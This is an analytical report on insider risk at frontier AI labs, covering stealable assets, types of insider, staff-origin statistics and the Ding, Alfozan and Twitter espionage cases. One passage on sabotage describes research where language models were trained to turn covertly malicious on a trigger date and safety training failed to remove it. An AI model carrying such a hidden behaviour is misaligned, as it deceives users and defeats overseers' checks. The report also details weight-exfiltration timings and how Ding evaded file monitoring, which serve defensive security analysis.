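# Insider risk and loyalty in multinational teams developing frontier AI

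## What is an insider risk in a frontier AI lab?

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or secrets does harm with that access, whether by choice, under pressure or through carelessness. Banks, armies and weapons laboratories have long dealt with it. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence started more recently, and their task is complicated because much of what they own is information that anyone with access can copy, and because they hire from all over the world, including from countries whose governments would like that information.

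A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Chinese examples include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. To train a model, engineers run a very large body of text, code and images through a program on thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the program's internal numbers step by step to improve its outputs. This takes months and costs a great deal, so stealing a model saves the thief time and money. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in October 2026, the leading companies have quickly added thousands of employees. A vendor of monitoring software quoted in the report has a commercial interest in the issue, but he reasonably doubts that the companies' handling of insider risk has kept pace.

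### What an insider could take or damage

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them needs only chips and some software to run the model. The weights are also bulky, which helps the defender. Labs rarely publish the size of their models, but a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. If the lab caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold it at one megabyte per second, a full copy takes about 23 days. Over an uncapped one-gigabit connection, it takes about four and a half hours. A thief who will settle for a slightly worse model can round each number to half a byte and cut either time to a quarter. Two terabytes also fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, so a network cap does little unless the lab also controls who can connect which devices to which machines.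 Still, copying this much data takes time, and a lab can slow the transfer, log it or require a second person's approval.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models, such as a way of filtering the data or a change in the model's structure that gets the same result from half the computation. Many of these methods can be described in a few sentences. So can the knowledge that a promising idea fails, which can save a rival months of work. A researcher who has spent a year on a method knows it from memory, so limits on file transfers don't stop her from describing it over dinner or using it in her next job, and doing so may leave no record.

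Stolen weights and stolen methods also differ in what the thief gains. Weights can be used immediately, but they lose value when better models appear. A method is useless to someone without chips and skilled engineers, but it can improve every model its owner trains afterwards. A state with a strong AI industry might therefore prefer the method, while a criminal group might prefer the weights.

Business and research plans include release dates, chip purchases, fundraising and the choice of which idea gets the next large training run. They quickly become outdated, and people keep them mostly in slides, on whiteboards and in conversation. This is why OpenAI, according to the report in Mint, tells its staff to wipe whiteboards after use, in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff, and to use laptop privacy screens on public transport. Meeting-room conversations are also vulnerable.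 Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record audio in a meeting room, though under a recording statute and not for theft of trade secrets.

An insider can also damage the training process without stealing anything. Someone with the right access could tamper with the training data, weaken a test that would have caught dangerous behaviour, or spoil a training run and set the lab back by weeks. The worst sabotage would leave a hidden behaviour in the finished model. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, cites experiments in which researchers trained language models to turn covertly malicious on a certain date. Later safety training did not fully remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it on purpose, so the result is relevant to what an insider could do, but it is not evidence that any insider has done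 it. Still, a lab cannot count on ordinary safety training to remove behaviour that a saboteur has planted.

In practice, one person's job may involve several of these four assets. An insider can also do harm with a model without removing it from the lab. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a legal article of July 2026, points out that a lab's internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions. An employee who tests whether such a model can help with a chemical weapon may obtain that help during the test.

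### Who counts as an insider

Security specialists use the word "insider" in two senses. Martin and Mercer use it only for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, the government's technical authority on personnel security, long defined an insider similarly, as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. In 2023 it widened the definition to anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, and it now calls the dangerous minority "insider threats". Martin and Mercer remark that the new wording makes literally everyone an insider.

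The broad sense is more useful for a lab, because managers can list who has access to what but cannot say in advance which engineer will do harm. A definition that includes betrayal also tempts them to look for a type of person. The access list extends beyond the payroll to contractors, cleaners, visiting researchers and secondees (people who work in one organisation while another body or a government still employs them). A researcher who resigns loses her access and is no longer an insider in the sense used here, but she still remembers what she learned, which is presumably why the British definition includes former staff.

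(Martin and Mercer extend their own definition to AI systems that hold a company's trust, by replacing "person" with "entity". The insiders in what follows are human.)

Insider risk depends as much on access as on the person. Martin and Mercer define a security risk as the harm likely to arise if nobody takes further action. By that definition, a contented engineer who can copy the full model weights without help may be a larger risk than an angry colleague who can access only the staff calendar.

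### How an insider comes to do harm

A deliberate insider usually joins in good faith and later decides to steal or sabotage, for money, out of resentment, for a cause or to get ahead in the next job. The best-known case of deliberate theft at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets. A coerced insider does much the same things because someone has threatened him or his family, or is blackmailing him. Randy Watt, a security consultant quoted in the Mint report, says that hostile outsiders look for personal secrets to use for blackmail, as well as technical secrets. Deliberate and coerced insiders may look alike in the access logs, but they call for different remedies, since a coerced person might come forward if he expected help.

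Carelessness is probably the most common kind of insider risk, although labs publish no counts. An employee leaves a laptop unlocked, sends a file to the wrong address or says too much to a friendly stranger. In one OpenAI training scenario, also in the Mint report, a spy with a child repeatedly turns up at a San Francisco playground and chats with an employee about work. If the employee answers, she does harm without meaning to and may never find out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security practices, which draws on what the forum's member labs do, recommends guarding against both negligent and malicious staff by giving each person only the access their job requires and making sensitive actions depend on more than one person.

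An infiltrated insider joins the lab in order to steal. Identity and background checks are most likely to work against this kind of insider, because the attack goes through the hiring process. They do much less about someone who was honest when hired and changed years later.

One kind of insider risk can lead to another. A careless remark may give a foreign intelligence service something to coerce someone with, and a person who first acts under threat may continue for money. Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous insiders are those whom a capable outside group, such as a hostile state's intelligence service, has recruited and now directs. Such a person may have volunteered, given in to a threat or joined the lab with the plan already made.

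### Disloyalty and divided loyalty

Disloyalty means knowingly breaking an obligation to the lab for someone else's sake, or having decided to do so. Divided loyalty is the situation of a person who owes something to two parties and has betrayed neither.

People who work at a frontier AI lab can have loyalties outside it without having done anything wrong. A researcher in California may be a citizen of another country, have parents there and feel attached to it, and still keep the confidentiality agreement she signed with her employer. A secondee's home ministry may pay his salary and expect a report each month, while the lab expects him to keep its results to himself. A recruit from a rival company still owes his old employer silence about methods that his new one would like to hear about. Such loyalties are not limited to foreigners. An American engineer with a reserve commission has them,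 and so does anyone who puts conscience or profession above the firm.

If a lab treats divided loyalty as disloyalty, it punishes people for their family ties and citizenship, and gives them a reason to hide the ties it most needs to know about. If it ignores divided loyalty, it overlooks how someone else could put pressure on its staff. Two obligations can coexist for a researcher's whole career unless a third party forces her to choose between them, for example when an official asks her parents what she is working on. Whether she then does harm as an insider depends partly on her character and partly on what the lab has arranged for that situation.

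### How international the teams are

Labs do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so every figure is an estimate, usually based on where paper authors took their first degree. Some of these figures are wrong.

One of the two sets of figures in Just Security comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It says that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This matches CSET's own summary, with three caveats. The group is small, and the most common origins were China (50 researchers), India (14), the United Kingdom (ten) and Taiwan (nine). "Foreign-born or foreign-educated" would, read literally, include an American who studied at Oxford. Just Security also dates the figure to July 2023, while CSET checked where these people worked as of September 2022.

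The other set of figures fails a check of its source. Just Security cites MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI researchers, as finding that 38 per cent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72 per cent of China-educated researchers work in the United States. (NeurIPS is the field's most prestigious conference.) Both numbers appear in *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, an unsigned "Version 3.0" on a web domain that hosts MacroPolo's archive. But MacroPolo had announced that it was closing and would publish no new work on its site, and the unsigned page describes its 4,622 researchers in one place as NeurIPS 2024 authors and in another as authors from three conferences.

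Just Security's figure of 38 per cent has a real source, but it belongs to an earlier year and a narrower group. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered NeurIPS 2022. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reports from that study that 38 per cent of the top researchers working in the United States had Chinese first degrees, against 37 per cent with American ones. Among all authors, wherever they worked, the share with Chinese first degrees was 47 per cent.

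The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026) is the newest count. It applies MacroPolo's method to more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. The Economist had earlier made a smaller count of the same conference, using 600 papers. The 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which reuses the original MacroPolo data.

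| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese first degree, all authors | 29% | 47% | 57% | 51% |
| Chinese first degree, authors working in the US | 27% | 38% | about 42% | about 35% |
| China-educated authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

The 42 per cent figure adds the rise of four percentage points since 2022 that Ma and Yang report to MacroPolo's base of 38 per cent. The two counts for 2025 differ on whether the Chinese-educated share of American research is still growing, but in both it is more than a third. The Economist puts the American-educated share at about the same level. The last row also rules out the 72 per cent figure, because if 69 per cent of China-educated authors work in China, at most 31 per cent can work in the United States.

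The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, according to a Stanford report summarised by Fortune (2026), although arrivals still exceed departures. Most scholars already there stay. Sheehan and Zhuang found that, of 100 Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later and ten were at Chinese ones.

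None of this measures citizenship. A researcher with a degree from Peking University may have been an American citizen for twenty years. The method can also count people who grew up in China as American. A Brookings analysis gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora, grew up in China and studied at Berkeley. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese account of The Economist's findings, wrongly describes the 35 per cent with Chinese degrees as Chinese. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) does give a figure for citizenship, but it covers students. It reports that people without US citizenship make up nearly half of those who earn AI-relevant doctorates at American universities.

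Data on researchers' backgrounds at individual labs are fragmentary. When Meta set up its "superintelligence" lab in 2025, a leaked list described half of the researchers as being from China. The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That group included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers could be quite different. Conference papers are a poor substitute for lab data because, as The Economist notes, much of America's leading talent now works in secretive labs, while Chinese academics have strong career reasons to publish.

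In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off its foreign-person employees (a legal category that excludes permanent residents) from two of its own models. Outsiders had no published figure they could use to work out how many employees lost access.

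## What have insiders at AI companies been caught doing?

The two best-documented criminal cases at American AI companies are about technical documents and recorded conversations. Neither is about a stolen model. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied papers on the computers that train Google's models. A jury convicted him in January 2026, and the judge threw out half of the verdict in August. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in a meeting room. He has pleaded not guilty, and most of what the public knows about him comes from prosecutors and is unproven. An older case at Twitter, where Saudi Arabia used employees to get information on its critics, did end in a conviction for working for a foreign state. (Companies also sue engineers who leave for a rival, but those disputes are mostly about what a recruit may bring along.)

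### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several technology companies and joined Google in 2019. He worked on the infrastructure of Google's AI supercomputers and had access to confidential documents about it. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he is a Chinese national who became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, so export-control law no longer counted him as a "foreign person" when he began copying documents.

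Prosecutors said in the March 2024 indictment that Ding pasted text from Google's internal files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Software that watches for known confidential files leaving the network would have had little to detect, because the PDFs were new files and the destination was a Google service.

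The jury found that he had taken trade secrets about Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This material resembles algorithmic secrets more than model weights.

Reports differ on how much he took, mostly because they count different things. According to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, prosecutors first alleged that he took more than 500 files, and later more than 1,000 unique files. The US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, puts the total at more than 2,000 pages, based on the evidence at trial. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), a Spanish-language report that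 cites Reuters, puts it at about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets. If both Infobae figures are right, more than 99 per cent of the pages contained no trade secrets, and a page count is a poor measure of the damage.

While he was copying the files, Ding was also involved with two companies in China. Around June 2022, within weeks of the first upload, he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a startup called Rongshu. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he visited the company in late 2022, and prosecutors said he joined its investor meetings from about December. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said that he told Google about neither company,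 and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge several times to make it look like he was at the office.

According to the 2024 indictment, Google saw in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded more files to another personal account, but it had not yet found his earlier uploads. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December, less than two weeks after downloading the earlier files from his cloud account to his own computer. A few days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Staff then locked his laptop, reviewed his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had gone on for a year.

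The evidence had been in the logs since the first one, about nineteen months earlier, but nobody had a reason to go through them until the company learned of a speech in Beijing.

### How much of the Ding verdict survived

American law has two offences for stealing trade secrets. For ordinary theft, which carries up to ten years in prison per count, prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen years per count, they must prove that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one. In February 2025 prosecutors sorted the stolen material into seven categories and charged Ding with both offences for each, for a total of fourteen counts.

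After an eleven-day trial, the jury convicted the former Google engineer on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026. An FBI official called it the first conviction ever on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts but let the seven counts of ordinary theft stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

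The ruling depended on timing. In the passage that Mint quotes, Chhabria found that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended that he would help the Chinese government when he did the copying, between May 2022 and April 2023. He did not find that Ding had no wish to help it. Some of the most striking evidence dates from after the copying. In late 2023, Ding applied for a "talent plan" in Shanghai, a government scheme to attract skilled people, and wrote in his application that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors had also presented evidence that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. On this reasoning, looking for a government patron after a theft does not turn the theft into espionage.

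On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, which the judge considered too little for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Less than two weeks earlier he had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* presents as a description of the same theft. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. He may have been referring to Ding's dealings with the Chinese state in August and to Ding's conduct towards Google in September, which is roughly how the two rulings divide.

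Articles that say Ding has fourteen convictions, or that he is awaiting sentencing, describe the case as it stood before these rulings. The case is still not over, and by October he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the State Department also sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The government can impose sanctions without a jury, so they do not revive the espionage counts.

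The defence also argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that nobody had proved any commercial use of them. The jury rejected this defence. But if the claim about access is even partly true, many other people could have done what Ding did, which would be a worrying weakness in Google's security.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen with an undergraduate degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a master's from Berkeley, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Like Ding, he was a permanent resident, and had been since 2020, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the criminal complaint. He could move around the building and use the company's internal tools, but he was not allowed to attend the meetings in the executive conference room where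 the device was found.

Prosecutors allege that he prepared for weeks, using a workplace AI tool between 17 August and 16 September to ask which rooms were free, where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and what was scheduled in a particular room on a particular day. According to 24 Kanal's Ukrainian report *В офісі OpenAI знайшли пристрій для підслуховування розмов керівництва*, the complaint also alleges that he used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a recorder that would run continuously, allow remote access and encrypt what it stored. Security cameras showed him near the room eight times in September.

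OpenAI found the recording device on 30 September, during what the Financial Times described as a routine check. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, a Polish summary of the BBC's reporting, dates the alleged installation to 28 September. The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, which hobbyists can buy, though OpenAI called it sophisticated. The Chinese firm Seeed Studio made it, but that is not evidence of Chinese involvement.

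Before confronting anyone, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it recorded Alfozan coming in and apparently looking behind the television. The same day, security staff checked an unattended bag elsewhere in the building and found a second, similar device, along with Alfozan's wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, or on 8 October according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026), and OpenAI dismissed him. The company reported no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

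Investigators say they found hundreds of audio files on his computer. Prosecutors allege that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and had more than 160 hours of audio, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of the Financial Times' reporting. A single bug in place for two days could have recorded at most 48 hours. If the dates and the total are right, most of the audio must come from earlier placements or other devices, and OpenAI did not notice the recording for about three weeks.

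Prosecutors allege that at least one recording is of a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They also allege that Alfozan kept AI-generated transcripts, sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some to Dropbox, and that his phone held images of a confidential document on a partnership with another company. These claims come from filings arguing for his detention, so prosecutors had every reason to present the evidence at its strongest. Even so, a jury that accepted the evidence would find it hard to believe the recording was accidental.

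None of this shows whom the recordings were for. The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors must prove that he deliberately recorded other people's conversations, or tried to, but not that anyone else received any recording. The Tom's Hardware headline *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* treats his guilt as settled, although the article makes clear that the charge includes neither theft of trade secrets nor economic espionage. Prosecutors had not charged him as a foreign agent either, according to reports up to 3 December 2026.

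### The argument over Alfozan's Saudi contacts

Alfozan's Saudi connection has come up mainly in the dispute over whether he should be jailed until trial. Prosecutors allege that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to come home for a job on an AI initiative. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a blog post relaying WIRED's reporting, says that in May 2026 this person wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and that Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. After his arrest, the Saudi consulate offered to help fund his bail, and prosecutors say a member of the Saudi military booked and paid for a flight for his wife and son.

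His searches inside OpenAI are more awkward for him. Prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's AI tool, about the company's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He looked for information on the ministry's visit to OpenAI on 9 September and afterwards tried to find out what had happened there, including from internal messages. In August and September he was also in touch with people from the ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha.

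Alfozan's conduct could be innocent. Antena 3 describes him as OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a regular presence in circles that connect Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia, and the minister openly attended a round table that Alfozan hosted. A man in that position would know officials, receive job offers and be curious about his employer's talks with his own government. His lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi state and portray him as a tinkerer who became too curious. The contacts alone fit that account about as well as they fit espionage, but the dozens of recorded meetings are harder to explain that way.

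The courts have also wavered over whether to detain Alfozan. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail, citing a "significant" risk that he would not return to court (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). By late November Judge Chhabria, who had also tried Ding, doubted whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge (Engadget, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Tse cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan had spied for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Alfozan was to pay half of the bond, and three old friends were to guarantee the rest (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi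 Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), the defence argues that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that the defendant stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was assuming their investigation was complete. A bail ruling cannot settle this dispute, because the judge must assess whether the defendant will return to court and whether he is dangerous before a jury has heard any evidence.

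On 25 November, the day after the ruling, the Department of Justice asked the court to revoke the release. According to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, prosecutors argued that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him as much incentive to leave as he had in October. The court scheduled a hearing on the motion for 3 December 2026. The National reported that the trial was likely to begin in January.

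### The Twitter case and what proof of a state's hand looks like

In November 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees and a go-between with acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer whose job was to keep the site running. Prosecutors said both employees had used their access to look up users' private details, such as email addresses and telephone numbers, and that some of these users had criticised the Saudi government. They accused Alzabarah of viewing data from more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015.

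Twitter confronted Alzabarah in early December 2015 and sent him home. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial on the allegations against him. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about him. In August 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo on charges that included acting as a Saudi agent and money laundering, and acquitted him on several others. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

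To convict Abouammo on the agent charge, prosecutors had to prove that he had agreed to act under the direction or control of a foreign government. They had evidence of a luxury watch from a Saudi official, large payments through a relative's bank account and searches of the user accounts that the official cared about. In Ding's case, they had plans, applications and a sales pitch aimed at the Chinese state, but the judge found too little evidence of what he knew or intended while he was copying. In Alfozan's case, they have alleged messages, a job offer and help after the arrest, but have not charged any of it as work for Saudi Arabia.

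States may use staff without paying them, and a court may convict an insider of stealing without establishing whether a state was behind the theft. A company deciding whom to trust will usually have less evidence than the court did.

### What the cases have in common

Ding, Abouammo, Alzabarah and Alfozan all had genuine jobs and ordinary access. In the AI cases, Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload, and Alfozan had worked at OpenAI for about thirteen months before the first searches that prosecutors cite. A background check at hiring could not have found conduct that had not yet happened, though it might have found some of the connections that later mattered.

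Serious suspicion usually began with something other than the access logs. Google learned of a speech in Beijing, OpenAI looked behind a television, and Twitter reportedly received a warning from intelligence officials. The logs then supplied detail about someone already under suspicion. Ding's December upload is a partial exception, because Google's monitoring flagged it but his explanation satisfied the investigator.

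The men also left traces that a more careful person would have avoided. Ding used his own name when presenting himself as head of a competing venture. If the complaint is accurate, Alfozan used his employer's own tool to ask about executive meetings and left his wallet in a bag with a recorder. Each man is proven or alleged to have had an outside tie that his company did not fully know about or understand. How a government turns such a tie into leverage is a separate question, since Ding seems to have acted largely on his own initiative.

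### Why detected cases cannot give the true rate

Some people in the industry think the court record shows only a small part of the problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, used the figure "90%" in a claim about Chinese spies at AI companies. He published no evidence for it, so it is only an opinion. His time in a lab gives it some weight, but researchers do not normally see what security teams find.

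Even if the figure were right, it could mean much less than it seems to. Suppose it is the chance that at least one person at a company of 5,000 works for Chinese intelligence. If every employee were equally likely to do so, a risk of about one in 2,200 each would produce the figure. If only 1,000 were plausible candidates, the risk for each would be about one in 435. On this reading, someone could hold Coxon's view and still expect nearly every colleague from China to be honest.

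The known cases cannot confirm or refute a figure like that. The number of public cases is the number of real ones, multiplied by the chance that the company discovers a case and the chance that a discovered case becomes public. Suppose both AI cases are genuine. The true number is eight if companies discover half of all cases and half of those become public, but 200 if companies discover one in twenty and one in five of those becomes public. Nothing in the Ding or Alfozan files shows which assumptions are closer to the truth. If a company dismisses someone quietly, to protect its reputation or keep its secrets out of court, the case isn't counted.

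Companies are also more likely to detect copied files and hidden devices than a method that someone passes on from memory. None of these cases involved model weights, but that is weak reassurance because a capable intelligence service would presumably take more care than Ding did. And if a security team reads the logs of its Chinese and Saudi staff more closely than everyone else's, it will catch more Chinese and Saudi offenders even if all groups offend at the same rate.

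Counts can also be too high. Anyone listing convicted AI spies in spring 2026 would have included Ding and then had to remove him in August. Alfozan would not belong on a list of people charged with spying for a state at an AI company, regardless of how headlines describe him.

Court cases also lag years behind the conduct they describe, so the current record mostly covers a time when the labs were smaller and their secrets were worth less to a foreign government. Ding began copying files in May 2022, was charged in March 2024 and received a verdict in January 2026. At Twitter, more than seven years passed between Alzabarah's first alleged searches and Abouammo's conviction. An engineer who started copying files in the autumn of 2026 and went undetected for as long as Ding did would not be found until the spring of 2028.

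## How does a government gain a hold over a researcher?

Linwei Ding seems to have sought a patron in the Chinese state on his own initiative. A government can also make the first move, and it then needs a hold over someone inside the lab, either through something she wants or something she is afraid of losing. Recruiters usually build this hold slowly. A recruiter makes contact for an innocent reason, learns what the researcher works on and what she lacks, does her a favour and asks for something harmless in return. By the time a request is clearly improper, she may already have broken a rule and have a reason to keep quiet.

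Labs don't publish counts of such approaches. The closest official figure is from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which identified about 2,900 attempts by foreign actors to get sensitive information or technology from security-cleared companies and universities in fiscal 2025. That was about 7 per cent more than the year before, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian summary of a New York Times investigation from December 2026. Much of frontier labs' work falls outside the clearance system, so the figure is at best a rough sign of foreign interest in American technology.

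### Money, job offers and talent programmes

An offer of money can look like ordinary business. A consultant or investor offers an engineer a fee for a short report on public research. The next assignment pays better and asks for something slightly less public. Once she has taken money for confidential material, the payer can threaten to expose her and no longer has to pay well. This can work on people of any nationality who have debts or ambitions. Ahmad Abouammo, the American in the Twitter case, passed on users' data for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to prosecutors cited by Mint. Money leaves traces, such as unexplained income, an undeclared second job or a trip that someone else paid for, but an employer rarely sees them.

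Startup founders can give away secrets without anyone recruiting them. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* reports that the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center has warned startups about international pitch competitions with Chinese backing, where entrants often have to hand over intellectual property and personal information. Anyone checking later can ask for the entry forms and slides, which show what the founder disclosed.

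In a state talent programme, a ministry or city advertises salaries, research money and housing for scientists who will move there or work there for part of the year. Applicants describe what they would bring, and those whom officials select sign a contract with a local university or company. The risk begins with the application, because an employee of a leading lab can improve her chances by promising her employer's methods. If she keeps her old job, the contract also gives her a second employer with a claim on her results.

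The best-known Chinese scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and also recruited people with no family connection to China, such as Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying to federal authorities about his part in the plan. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets. Many governments pay to attract scientists, and joining such a programme is not in itself a crime. The warning sign is concealment, for example when a researcher lists a foreign affiliation on a paper but never mentioned it to her employer.

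### Appeals to patriotism

A government doesn't have to pay a researcher who wants to help. A consular official might meet her at a reception for expatriates, praise her work and invite her to give a talk in her home country. After the talk, he might ask her to advise a ministry on its AI plans. Her advice is more useful if she draws on what she knows from work, and a question about her employer's next model may seem natural in that conversation.

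A government can appeal to citizens, emigrants and sometimes their children, if they feel attached to the country. This leaves less useful evidence than any other route, because a researcher who goes to consular receptions looks the same from outside whether or not anyone has recruited her there. The argument over Abdulrahman Alfozan's messages from Saudi contacts is partly about this problem.

### Friendship and romance

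Early in 2026, a woman started talking to an engineer from Google's AI division who was exercising at a gym in New York. She said she came from a Californian town near the one where he had grown up, and that she also liked climbing. He turned down her invitation to dinner. The next day he met her again near his hotel, found the coincidences suspicious and reported them to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy. Key4biz's account includes no charge against her, so this remains the company's judgement. If it was right, she had studied him beforehand, and his report was the only sign of the approach.

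A member of Google's security team told The New York Times that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or seduction to get secrets, had nearly doubled in a year. Many of the targets worked on AI. The increase is hard to interpret without the number of cases, and employees will probably report more odd encounters just after a training session. Key4biz reports that some companies have discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences. That would be a poor rule, because a married employee who has an affair is easier to blackmail.

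OpenAI warns its staff that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. In one story from OpenAI's training, a foreign spy service sent a blond woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he declined, it sent a red-haired woman and then a young man. The playground scenario in the same training involves a similar approach without the romance. OpenAI also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, according to Mint, which makes it a little harder for strangers to identify them.

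Some consultants and former officials make larger claims. A former counterintelligence officer told The Times of London that it was "so prevalent" for foreign operatives to marry a target and have children as part of a lifelong operation. James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting said he was getting an enormous number of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women. TechSpot reports only one example of such a marriage, between a Russian operative and an American aerospace employee, though others may well exist. Mulvenon's firm also works on the risks of Chinese investment, and ordinary romance fraudsters send messages like the ones he describes. A lab that treated such anecdotes as evidence would end up suspecting its employees' Chinese wives and girlfriends.

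### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

A government may try to gain a hold over a researcher through a personal relationship, and citizenship of the country where the researcher works may not protect against such an approach.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an affair between Jensen Huang and a woman who US intelligence officials had concluded was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to a New York Times report of 29 October 2026. In this account, Huang acknowledged the affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November, after a report of an alleged second affair, with an Nvidia executive. The board reinstated him 11 days later, under pressure from President Trump.

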